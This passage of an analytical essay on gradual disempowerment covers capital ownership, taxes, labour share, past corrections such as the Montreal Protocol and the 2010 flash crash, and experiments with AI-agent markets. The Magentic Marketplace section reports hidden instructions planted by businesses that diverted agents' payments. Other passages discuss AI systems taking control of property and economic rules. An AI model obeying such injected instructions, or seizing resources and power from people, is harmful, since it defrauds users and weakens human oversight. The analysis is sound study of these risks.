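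Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures, although it would then pay more money and lose more of teenagers' time. Competition may have held Meta back, and it might accept stricter limits if its rivals had them too. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, suggests instead that Meta is trying to constrain its rivals. Either way, Meta agreed to the two-hour limit without waiting for them, so competition had not made every safeguard impossible.

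Experiments give some idea of how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking posts better. Abandoning ranking seems likely to lose a lot, since people used Facebook and Instagram less without it and used X more with it. Pushing hostile posts down seems to lose much less. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though they may have missed a small loss. If X did the same for everyone, creators would also have less reason to write such posts, but an experiment on 1,256 people can't measure that benefit.

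## Would ownership and taxes keep an automated economy answerable to people?

State governments got Meta to change its apps by suing it, and those governments depend on voters who mostly live on wages. Optimists argue that people could still direct an economy that no longer paid them wages, because they would own the machines and could tax whatever they didn't own. Critics doubt that people would keep either their ownership or their power to tax.

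### Somebody owns the ore

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander worried that a steel company and a maker of mining robots might keep each other in business without any human customers. The economist Robert Murphy replied in FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016) that the steel has to be made from iron ore. If people own the ore, the robots can't multiply without their consent. If nobody owns it, he argued, the problem is the same as cattle overgrazing public land, and the remedy is to assign owners, even to regions of space.

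Murphy also relied on a theory of value that the economist Carl Menger introduced in 1871. Under that theory, vineyards are expensive because drinkers will pay a lot for wine. Similarly, every firm, however automated, stays in business only by supplying something that a customer somewhere down the supply chain wants. Murphy concluded that machines could control only what they had earned by serving the original human owners.

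Murphy's argument explains how machines would get their first resources, but not what would happen next. If an automated company can keep its earnings, it can become the final customer, and the ore's value will then come from the company's own demand. Markets give more weight to the demand of wealthier buyers, whether they are people or automated companies. The protection Murphy describes therefore lasts only as long as people hold most of the wealth.

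In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson argues that ownership and taxes would keep an automated economy answerable to people. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also doesn't see why competition would lead AI systems to own capital themselves, since a person can compete just as well by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

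A critic answered that competition pushes down ordinary companies' profits too, yet some still make profits, reinvest them and gain lasting advantages of scale. Davidson conceded that AI wages might stay slightly above running costs.

### Shares that most people don't have

Even if people own everything, most of them may own very little. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help make computers or robots, so automation would do little to raise its value.

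In the past, accumulating capital tended to limit its owners' share of income. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is worth less than the first two, while a worker becomes more valuable when there are plenty of hammers. Trammell and Patel argue that this is why capital's share in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that can use hammers would remove this limit, because owners could keep adding both without running short of hands. Capital's share could then approach 100%.

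Giving everybody an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company, may not give them much of the gains from automation. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that during an economic revolution most of the growth happens in new firms, which such funds don't hold. Many of those firms also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains. Trammell and Patel add that the fraction of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

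In the debate over Davidson's notes, one participant pointed out that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another replied, rightly it seems, that such restrictions would keep out AI investors at least as much as human ones. The gaps in index funds are a reason to expect wealth to concentrate among a few well-connected people, which Davidson expects anyway, but they don't explain how wealth would pass from people to machines.

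### Aristocrats and managers

Millidge's explanation starts with Duvenaud's example of the landowning aristocrats, who became a minor force within 100 to 200 years. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay noted that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that people remember the families that survived and forget the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Both can be right, because a family can keep its money after losing its power. Millidge expects something similar for humanity, with most people living far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks over decades or centuries.

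Owners can also lose control of what they still own. An investor with shares in 500 companies has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's managers work on it all day. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster than the owners and operate in industries the owners don't understand. Kulveit's example of the British king also applies, since the tax office still collects in his name but he can't spend the money.

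One commenter thought that a good solution to alignment would resolve most of the objection about control. If people owned 90% of the capital, 90% of the AI managers would work loyally to enrich them, whereas aristocrats could not count on such loyalty from their factory managers. The objection is therefore largely about misalignment, as Christiano and Davidson would expect, although even loyal managers would do nothing for people who had no capital.

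### Owners who spend and owners who save

Even perfectly loyal managers can't stop owners from falling behind if those owners spend more of their income than others do. Suppose two funds each start with $100 million and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything, while the owners of the second live on it, withdrawing 4% of its value each year, so it grows by 6%.

| | Start | After 30 years | After 60 years |
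|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that reinvests everything | $100 million | $1,745 million | $30,448 million |
| Fund that people live on | $100 million | $574 million | $3,299 million |
| Second fund's share of the total | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| What its owners spend in a year | $4 million | $23 million | $132 million |

After 60 years the owners spend 33 times as much as at the start, but their share of the wealth has fallen from half to a tenth. Their share falls much faster than the investor's in Christiano's example because they save only 60% of their income, while the investor saved 95%. As in the land example, they are much richer but could still be outbid for something scarce.

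Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that AI would freeze the distribution of wealth, because everyone would have equally good investment advice and so earn the same return. Both funds here earn the same return, but the distribution still changes. The distribution would freeze only if everyone also saved at the same rate.

But if the owners kept spending $4 million a year no matter how rich they became, their share would level off at about 38%. Davidson noted in the same debate that staying alive would probably cost very little compared with what someone with decent savings today could earn.

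If patient savers always win, they should already own the world. Christiano argues in *Machine intelligence and capital* that they don't because people have always been the most valuable resource, and nobody can own the next generation. Fortunes pass to heirs with their own ideas, and owners have to hire workers who can ask for more. Machines that owners could copy and instruct would remove this obstacle, so past dynasties' failure to take over is weak evidence about the future.

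Millidge describes the loss as a leak. If the original owners lose 1% of their remaining share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, their share halves after 69 rounds. He thinks the real rate is probably above 50% a round, which would leave them with less than 1% of their original share after seven.

Both calculations assume that no money flows back, and taxes could change that. If a government took 2% of the first fund's value every year and paid it into the second, both would grow by 8% and stay equal. A 1% tax would slow the decline in the second fund's share and eventually stop it at 25%. The 2% tax takes only a fifth of the first fund's return, much less than the rate Davidson mentions. The arithmetic therefore supports those who trust taxes, but it is uncertain whether a government would keep collecting them and passing on the money.

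### Property needs a state

Kulveit argues that property and taxes share the weakness of depending on the state. Davidson asked why this would be any worse than today, when property already depends entirely on enforcement. The reply was that people who lose their savings now can live on their wages, whereas people who have only savings would lose everything.

Oliver Habryka, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, says that property ownership has historically not survived changes of this size. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that it might, because AI systems that owned property would want stable rules, and confiscating human wealth would show every other owner that its property could be taken next. Assadi acknowledges that this works only if the AI systems would lose more than they gained by changing the rules. They might settle on a rule that protects only AI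 property, which would be about as simple as the present one.

A state could also stop serving its citizens while humans still ran it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, makes an argument about democracy similar to Duvenaud's, and adds that elites who no longer need the population to produce or fight would have no reason to fund a basic income either. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case.

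In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson describes a less extreme way the same problem could arise. He distinguishes networkers, who handle information and could work from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, from caretakers, who had to go out because they looked after something local, such as patients or buildings. Motors replaced muscles, and the telegraph and telephone made human brains more useful, so large organizations needed more and more networkers to run them in the twentieth century. This educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can do the networkers' work and makes administration cheaper, so Myerson expects larger organizations directed by fewer people.

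This argument doesn't depend on AI being misaligned or human work ending, since the caretakers keep their jobs. It is also easier to check than most, because statisticians already count managers and measure the size of firms. The link to democracy is more speculative, and Myerson says all current predictions about AI's social effects are informed speculation. He suggests strengthening the local foundations of political institutions and taxing AI to subsidize education, since people will study less if employers pay less for human intelligence.

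### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil revenue and have little incentive to look after their people. They say most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich countries where citizens get free schooling and health care. Saudi citizens' position resembles relative disempowerment, since they live comfortably but can't vote their rulers out, and their government doesn't need their taxes.

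Researchers disagree about whether oil causes this. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. They argue that many oil states were autocracies before they had any oil.

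Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves much of its oil income in a fund that invests abroad. By 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Governments of both left and right have mostly kept to a rule that limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year. Norwegians have done roughly what the optimists recommend, by taxing a valuable resource heavily and owning shares in companies around the world.

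AI would arrive in many countries that already have elections and courts, so Norway is a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the state still needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. No country has yet tested whether a democracy can survive when the state doesn't need its citizens in these ways. The Norwegian case also suggests acting early, because voters there decided what to do with the oil money while they still had plenty of other influence.

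### A tax on tokens

Automation threatens government revenue because most countries tax work more heavily than capital. Irwin, Wu and Barez quote a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, the maximum falls from 37.5% of output to about 17%.

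Irwin and colleagues propose to make up for this by taxing the tokens that AI companies sell, at a percentage of the sale price. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Since a company could underreport its sales, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the number of tokens. If that failed, the provider would apply an average rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside.

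The tax would apply only to final consumers. Companies that buy AI services from each other would pay nothing, because taxing every step of production would discourage investment. That is standard advice for an economy in which people do the consuming, and the proposal is explicitly limited to that stage. In the production web, though, automated companies trade mainly with one another, so the tax would miss most of the economy just when people needed the revenue. Governments would then have to tax capital itself. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive capital tax and think it would have to be global, since otherwise owners could move their capital to wherever taxes were lowest.

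### Trading only with one another

If ownership and taxes both fail, people could still make things for each other, as they did before AI, and ignore the machine economy. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines when people would want to do this.

In the simplest version of the model, two parties, such as a human community and a group of AI agents, have a fixed amount of money between them. Each chooses what fraction to spend on the other's products and what fraction to spend at home, and never changes these fractions. Money spent at home stays there, while money spent on the other party's products comes back only if that party buys something in return.

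Suppose people get 1 unit of value from each dollar they spend on human products and 1.8 units from each dollar they spend on AI products, while AI agents spend all their money on human products. If people buy only from one another, they end up with all the money and get 1 unit per dollar in the economy each round. If they buy only from the AI agents, they hold half the money on average, so they get only 0.9 units per dollar in the economy. Buying from the AI agents is worthwhile only if AI products give people at least twice as much value per dollar as human products. This threshold rises as the AI agents buy less from people.

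| Share of their money that AI agents spend on human products | How many times as good AI products must be |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

If AI agents buy nothing from people, no improvement is large enough, because the money people spend on AI products never returns to them. An economy with no trade between people and AI agents is therefore always an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues extend the model to more parties and find equilibria in which much more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to weaker ones.

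The model treats a whole community as one buyer, but its members choose separately what to buy. A single shopper who switches to AI products gets 1.8 instead of 1 and hardly affects how much money the community has. If everyone switches, they all end up with 0.9. As on Pigou's narrow road, each person makes a sensible choice and the group ends up worse off, so people would probably not buy only from one another unless a rule required it.

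The thresholds also depend on the assumption that prices never change. In an ordinary economy, wages and prices in a community that was losing money would fall until its products were cheap enough for outsiders to buy. That usually restores trade, though possibly at wages too low to live on. The title's claim is therefore much stronger than the model supports.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, accounts for how purchases can change people's circumstances. For example, a community that leaves all its work to cheap outside AI can lose jobs and the chance to grow. The same framework covers skills. In one example, a beginner earns a reward of 15 by handing a task to AI and 10 by doing it alone. But working alone brings a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled, and only highly skilled people can earn 100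 on a new kind of problem. With these numbers, the beginner should do the task alone. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates a possible trap but doesn't show how common it is.

Living apart from the machine economy also takes land, water and energy. People who own these can always fall back on trading with one another, which makes Murphy's point about the ore more important than he suggested. Anyone who has to rent them must earn money from the owners.

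### What workers' share of income shows

Pay and benefits for employees in the United States made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

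Statisticians define labour's share in several ways, so the gap between this figure and the 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not show that workers lost a sixth of their share within two years. Suppose an economy has an income of $100. Employees receive $50, self-employed people earn $9, companies and landlords take $34, and the government collects $7 in sales taxes and similar charges. Employees' pay is 50% of the total. But a shopkeeper's earnings come partly from work, so an economist might count $6 of the $9 as labour income, which brings labour's share to 56%. Leaving the taxes out of the total reduces it to $93 and raises labour's share to about 60%, without any change in the economy itself.

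A fair comparison has to stay within one series. Another labor share series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that this share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Both series show a decline, and it is large.

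Much of the fall in labour's share of income happened before 2015, when AI could do very little office work. Economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms. The latest drop could partly reflect the huge profits of companies that sell chips and computing power during the AI boom. Labour's share also doesn't show who receives the rest of the income. Higher profits benefit a retired nurse whose pension fund owns shares, but not a worker without savings.

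The figures show how much people rely on wages and how much on ownership, and the balance is moving towards ownership in a country where two in five people own no shares. They could also help to test Trammell and Patel's argument. If machines still need human workers, the enormous investment in data centres should eventually make workers scarcer and raise their share of income. If that share keeps falling for years as the machines multiply, that would suggest that capital has begun to replace labour across the economy.

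## Can a process with no one in charge be corrected?

If capital does replace labour, people who want to keep their influence will have to change the rules of an economy that nobody runs. Critch's account of robust processes suggests this will be difficult, because feedback returns such a process to its course after a disturbance. But people have corrected several harmful processes that had no one in charge.

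### Ozone, acid rain and a fishery

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. No manufacturer wanted to destroy it, but any manufacturer that gave up CFCs alone risked losing customers to the rest. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only halved the use of CFCs and later banned them. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered by the treaty. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

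The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of CFC consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to go first. Members also stopped trading CFCs with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Monitoring continued after the ban, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

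The United States used a market to reduce acid rain, which comes largely from the sulphur dioxide that coal-fired power stations emit. A 1990 law capped their emissions at about half the 1980 level and gave them tradable permits, each for one ton. Suppose two power stations emit 100 tons each and get 50 permits each. The first can cut a ton for $100 and the second for $400. If each makes its own cuts, they spend $25,000 together. If the first cuts all 100 tons and sells its permits to the second for $250 each, the cuts cost $10,000 and both stations save money. The government needs to measure emissions, but it doesn't need to know what cutting them would cost, which partly answers Hayek's objection to planners.

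Between 1990 and 2004, sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations fell by 36%, while coal-fired electricity generation rose by 25%. Emissions fell partly because of emissions trading and partly because cheaper rail transport made it easier to buy low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a shared resource made their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described about 100 fishers at Alanya in Turkey who had been fighting over the best spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed to draw lots each September for a list of named sites. Every day each boat moved one site to the east, and from January it moved back to the west, so everyone got a turn at the good sites. The rules were easy to enforce because anyone who took a good site out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

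Pigou's drivers could also take turns. If each took the wide road every other day, their journeys would alternate between 60 and 30 minutes and average 45. But thousands of strangers can't easily check whose turn it is. Ostrom also reported failures, including the fishery at Bodrum, where about 400 fishers with different kinds of boats never agreed on rules.

### Why carbon is slower

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Carbon taxes and permit schemes cover only just over a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, often at a low price.

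Scientists can measure carbon emissions about as well as they could measure CFCs. The larger difference is what each country gains by acting. A US government study in the 1980s estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country took part, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States therefore had good reason to act alone, unlike a driver on Pigou's roads. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries.

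| | Ozone | Sulphur | Alanya | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the harm | Instruments tracked the ozone layer | Monitors in chimneys | Fishers saw the conflicts | Instruments track emissions and temperature |
| Finding the source | A few dozen manufacturers | A few hundred large power stations | About 100 fishers | Almost everyone |
| Substitute | New chemicals within a few years | Low-sulphur coal and filters | Other sites on the list | Expensive until recently |
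| Who could correct it | Governments with trade restrictions | Congress | The fishers themselves | No authority over all countries |

In the three successes, people could measure the harm, find those responsible, offer them an alternative and enforce a rule. Whoever made the correction also had power that didn't depend on the harmful activity. Congress could pass a law whether or not power companies liked it, although it won some of them over by giving away most permits.

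Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions is essential, but the carbon case suggests that measuring a harm and knowing its cause aren't enough. It also shows that conditions can improve. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and Britain's emissions are now less than half their 1990 level, partly because it replaced coal and partly because it imports more of the goods it once made.

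### Twenty minutes in May 2010

The harms above developed over decades, but on 6 May 2010 trading programs caused one that started and largely ended within half an hour. American share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

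High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so at 2:41 they began to sell too. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The selling program used trading volume as a proxy for demand, so this activity made it sell faster. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a rule like this one sells 900 in the next. If the same traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, even though no new buyer has arrived. The proxy failed in this case, and the price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

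The fall spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, so buyers disappeared. Some sell orders matched bids that brokers had posted only as placeholders, and a few well-known shares sold for a cent. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarizes the regulators' final report, describes the initial fall and the fall in individual shares as separate liquidity crises, in which sellers couldn't find buyers anywhere near the normal price. The Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points during the day and closed down 348.

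A five-second pause stopped the fall in the futures market. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected that further sales would push the price down too far and halted trading. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price began to recover, although the program kept selling until about 2:51.

Investigators struggled to assign blame. Compliance Week reported that their preliminary review found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. The exchange said the 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of that day's trading. In 2015 prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. The pause could work before any of this was settled, because it doesn't depend on who is selling or why.

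### Pauses that helped and pauses that didn't

Regulators extended this idea to individual shares. Hamilton (2010) reported that they expected exchanges to propose *circuit breakers*, rules that stop trading after a large price move. The first of these rules took effect that June and paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A later system blocks trades outside a range around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. A separate rule stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

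Share prices have not crashed in quite the same way since 2010, but this is weak evidence that the rules work, because such crashes were rare before the rules too. A badly designed pause can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being unable to sell hurried to sell before prices reached the limit. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule.

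The Bank of England is preparing for similar problems with AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes simulations of herding, in which many agents make the same trades at once. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, examines the risks to financial stability from agents that trade and make payments. According to Seers (2026), Breeden thought it unlikely that a person could check everything these agents do. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes two remedies from the speech for further study: including public policy goals in the agents' objectives, and a circuit breaker or kill switch for the whole market.

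### Designing an economy for agents

Financial markets had exchanges that could stop trading. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask what would fill that role if AI agents traded all kinds of goods and services with one another. They classify such economies by whether they emerge as people adopt agents or are designed, and by whether they are *permeable* (events inside affect the human economy and vice versa) or impermeable. The table gives an example of each combination.

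| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Shopping agents buy from ordinary online stores | Agents trade favours in credits that no shop accepts |
| Designed | Registered agents trade in a currency that people can exchange for dollars | Researchers let agents trade invented goods |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless people decide otherwise, an economy of AI agents will arise without deliberate design and be closely connected to the human economy. They warn that a crash among the agents could then spread to everyone else, and cite the 2010 flash crash as an example. A completely sealed agent economy would be safe but useless, so people have to choose how much to let through. No single company can make that choice. If one bank limits its agents' dealings with outsiders, the other banks stay connected and the first bank loses business.

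One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money so that a collapse in its value would do less damage to the wider economy. They also suggest giving every user the same amount of this currency to spend on shared resources such as computing power. If two people's agents are bidding for the last hotel room by the beach, the agent whose user cares more can bid more, and the other can keep its credits for something else. The aim, which comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is an outcome in which nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

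With equal budgets, wealth would no longer determine how much weight the market gives each person's preferences. But the agents still wouldn't be equally good at bidding, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. They expect agents to negotiate far more often than people could, so even a slight difference in skill could add up.

Other safeguards would make it easier to find out who caused harm. Agents would carry digital credentials that record, for example, how many sales they have completed, and the law could ban dealings with unregistered agents. People might have to prove that they are real individuals before receiving a budget, so that nobody could use false identities to collect more than one. Software would monitor the market and pass suspicious cases to a second automated system, which could freeze an account. Human experts would decide the hardest cases, using records that nobody could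 secretly alter.

These proposals would supply several things that helped with ozone and sulphur, especially a way to trace the source. But they depend on someone with the authority to exclude agents, and they remain largely untested as a system. The supervising software could also share the faults of the agents it supervises if both run on the same model.

### Agent markets on trial

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers order from agents for businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers chose among 300 Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers valued an order at twice the usual price of its items if it met all the customer's requirements and at nothing otherwise. For example, if a customer wants outdoor seating and tacos that usually cost $20, a suitable order for $18 leaves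 the customer 40 − 18 = $22 better off, while a $16 order from a restaurant without outdoor seating leaves the customer $16 worse off.

When the researchers gave each agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Customers did less well with ordinary search, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by about 4% under GPT-4o, 44% under GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% under Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

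The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their products. Speed would then become the market's proxy objective without any customer having asked for faster replies.

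Some businesses used false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to attract orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment from agents running on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well resist better. The market also had no repeat customers, who might have stopped using a dishonest restaurant.

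Anthropic then tried a market with real people and goods. In December 2025, 69 of its employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Claude agents negotiated for them for a week without consulting them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

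Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and goods changed hands in only one of them. In two of the versions, it randomly assigned some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and others Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Opus got $65 for a broken bicycle that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

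People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. People are unlikely to complain about a loss they can't see, so a regulator would have to look for it by comparing prices across agents, as Anthropic did.

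In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices used agents to exchange books. After a five-minute chat with each user, agents ranked two books in the same order as the user 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. This is the proxy consumer problem that Hadfield and Koh described, and better bargaining wouldn't solve it.

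Both experiments involved colleagues at one company with little reason to cheat each other. They show that agents can run a friendly market, but not what happens when firms profit from exploiting other people's agents. *The Automated but Risky Game* tested negotiations between buying and selling agents and found that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

### When the process weakens the people who would correct it

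The exchange was as able to stop trading after the flash crash as it was before. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people lose the wages, tax contributions and skills that give them influence over institutions, so a correction that would be easy at the start might be impossible 20 years later.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that short-sighted government could drive this loss. AI systems that compete for attention would make visible emergencies seem more urgent than slow dangers. Governments would move money and experts from prevention to emergencies and leave more decisions to AI because it is faster. Officials who rarely made such decisions would lose the ability to question them. The AI systems would keep pursuing the values people had given them years earlier, even if people had changed their minds.

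The paper expresses the loss of skill as an equation:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if unused)

If AI makes every decision and officials never practise, people's ability to question and change its decisions falls by 17% a year, so more than half is gone after four years. Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years with these values, and after 8 to 50 years with others. Ordinary safeguards, such as a formal right to challenge decisions, delay this point but don't prevent it.

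The equation can't support that conclusion, because it includes no way for capacity to grow. Capacity falls every year in which AI makes any decisions, whatever the other numbers are. Suppose training restored a tenth of the missing capacity each year. Capacity would then settle at about 37% of its full level if AI made every decision, and at about 71% if officials still made half of them and stayed in practice. Nobody knows how much capacity people would need to correct the system, so we can't say whether either level would be enough.

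Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. The paper reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of the budget to 52%. But the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was about 6% of the budget.

The proposed remedies are more useful than the model. Sahoo would give each institution that works on prevention a budget that politicians can't divert during an emergency, and would require people to deliberate over some important decisions even if AI could make them faster. The first remedy resembles the independence of many central banks, and the second resembles how airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. Both preserve the ability to correct mistakes even when nobody seems to need it. But a country that decides slowly may fall behind one that doesn't.

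### Changing the participants or changing the rules

People can try to correct a process by changing how its participants behave, either by building better-aligned AI or by making firms pay for the damage they do. They can also try to change the rules that all the participants act under. The table shows who favours each remedy and the best evidence for it.

| Remedy | Main supporters | Best evidence | Main weakness |
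|---|---|---|---|
| Better-aligned AI systems | Christiano, Davidson | Different models behave very differently in the same market | Firms may choose the systems that exploit others |
| Liability | Welfare economists, Hadfield and Koh | Firms have paid for their own faulty programs | Some harms have no single culprit |
| Tolls and permits | Welfare economists | Sulphur trading | Someone must measure the harm |
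| Market rules and limits on speed | Critch, financial regulators | The five-second pause in 2010 | A bad rule can cause a rush |
| Agreements among competitors | Critch, Shulman | The Montreal Protocol | Holdouts, and laws against collusion |
| Protecting people's influence | Kulveit and colleagues, Sahoo | Mostly argument and analogy | Nobody knows how much is enough |

Changing how one participant behaves can sometimes be enough to correct the process. According to the regulators' report on the flash crash, the same fund company had once sold just as many contracts over more than five hours, using methods that took account of price and time. If it had sold that way again, the crash might not have happened. The company also had a financial reason to be more careful, since selling into a falling market earned it a worse price.

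Liability works in a similar way when one firm is clearly at fault. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Regulators fined it $12 million for lacking proper controls. But they never accused the fund company in the flash crash of breaking a rule. A court would have had trouble dividing the damage among the fund company, the high-frequency traders and the firms that stopped buying.

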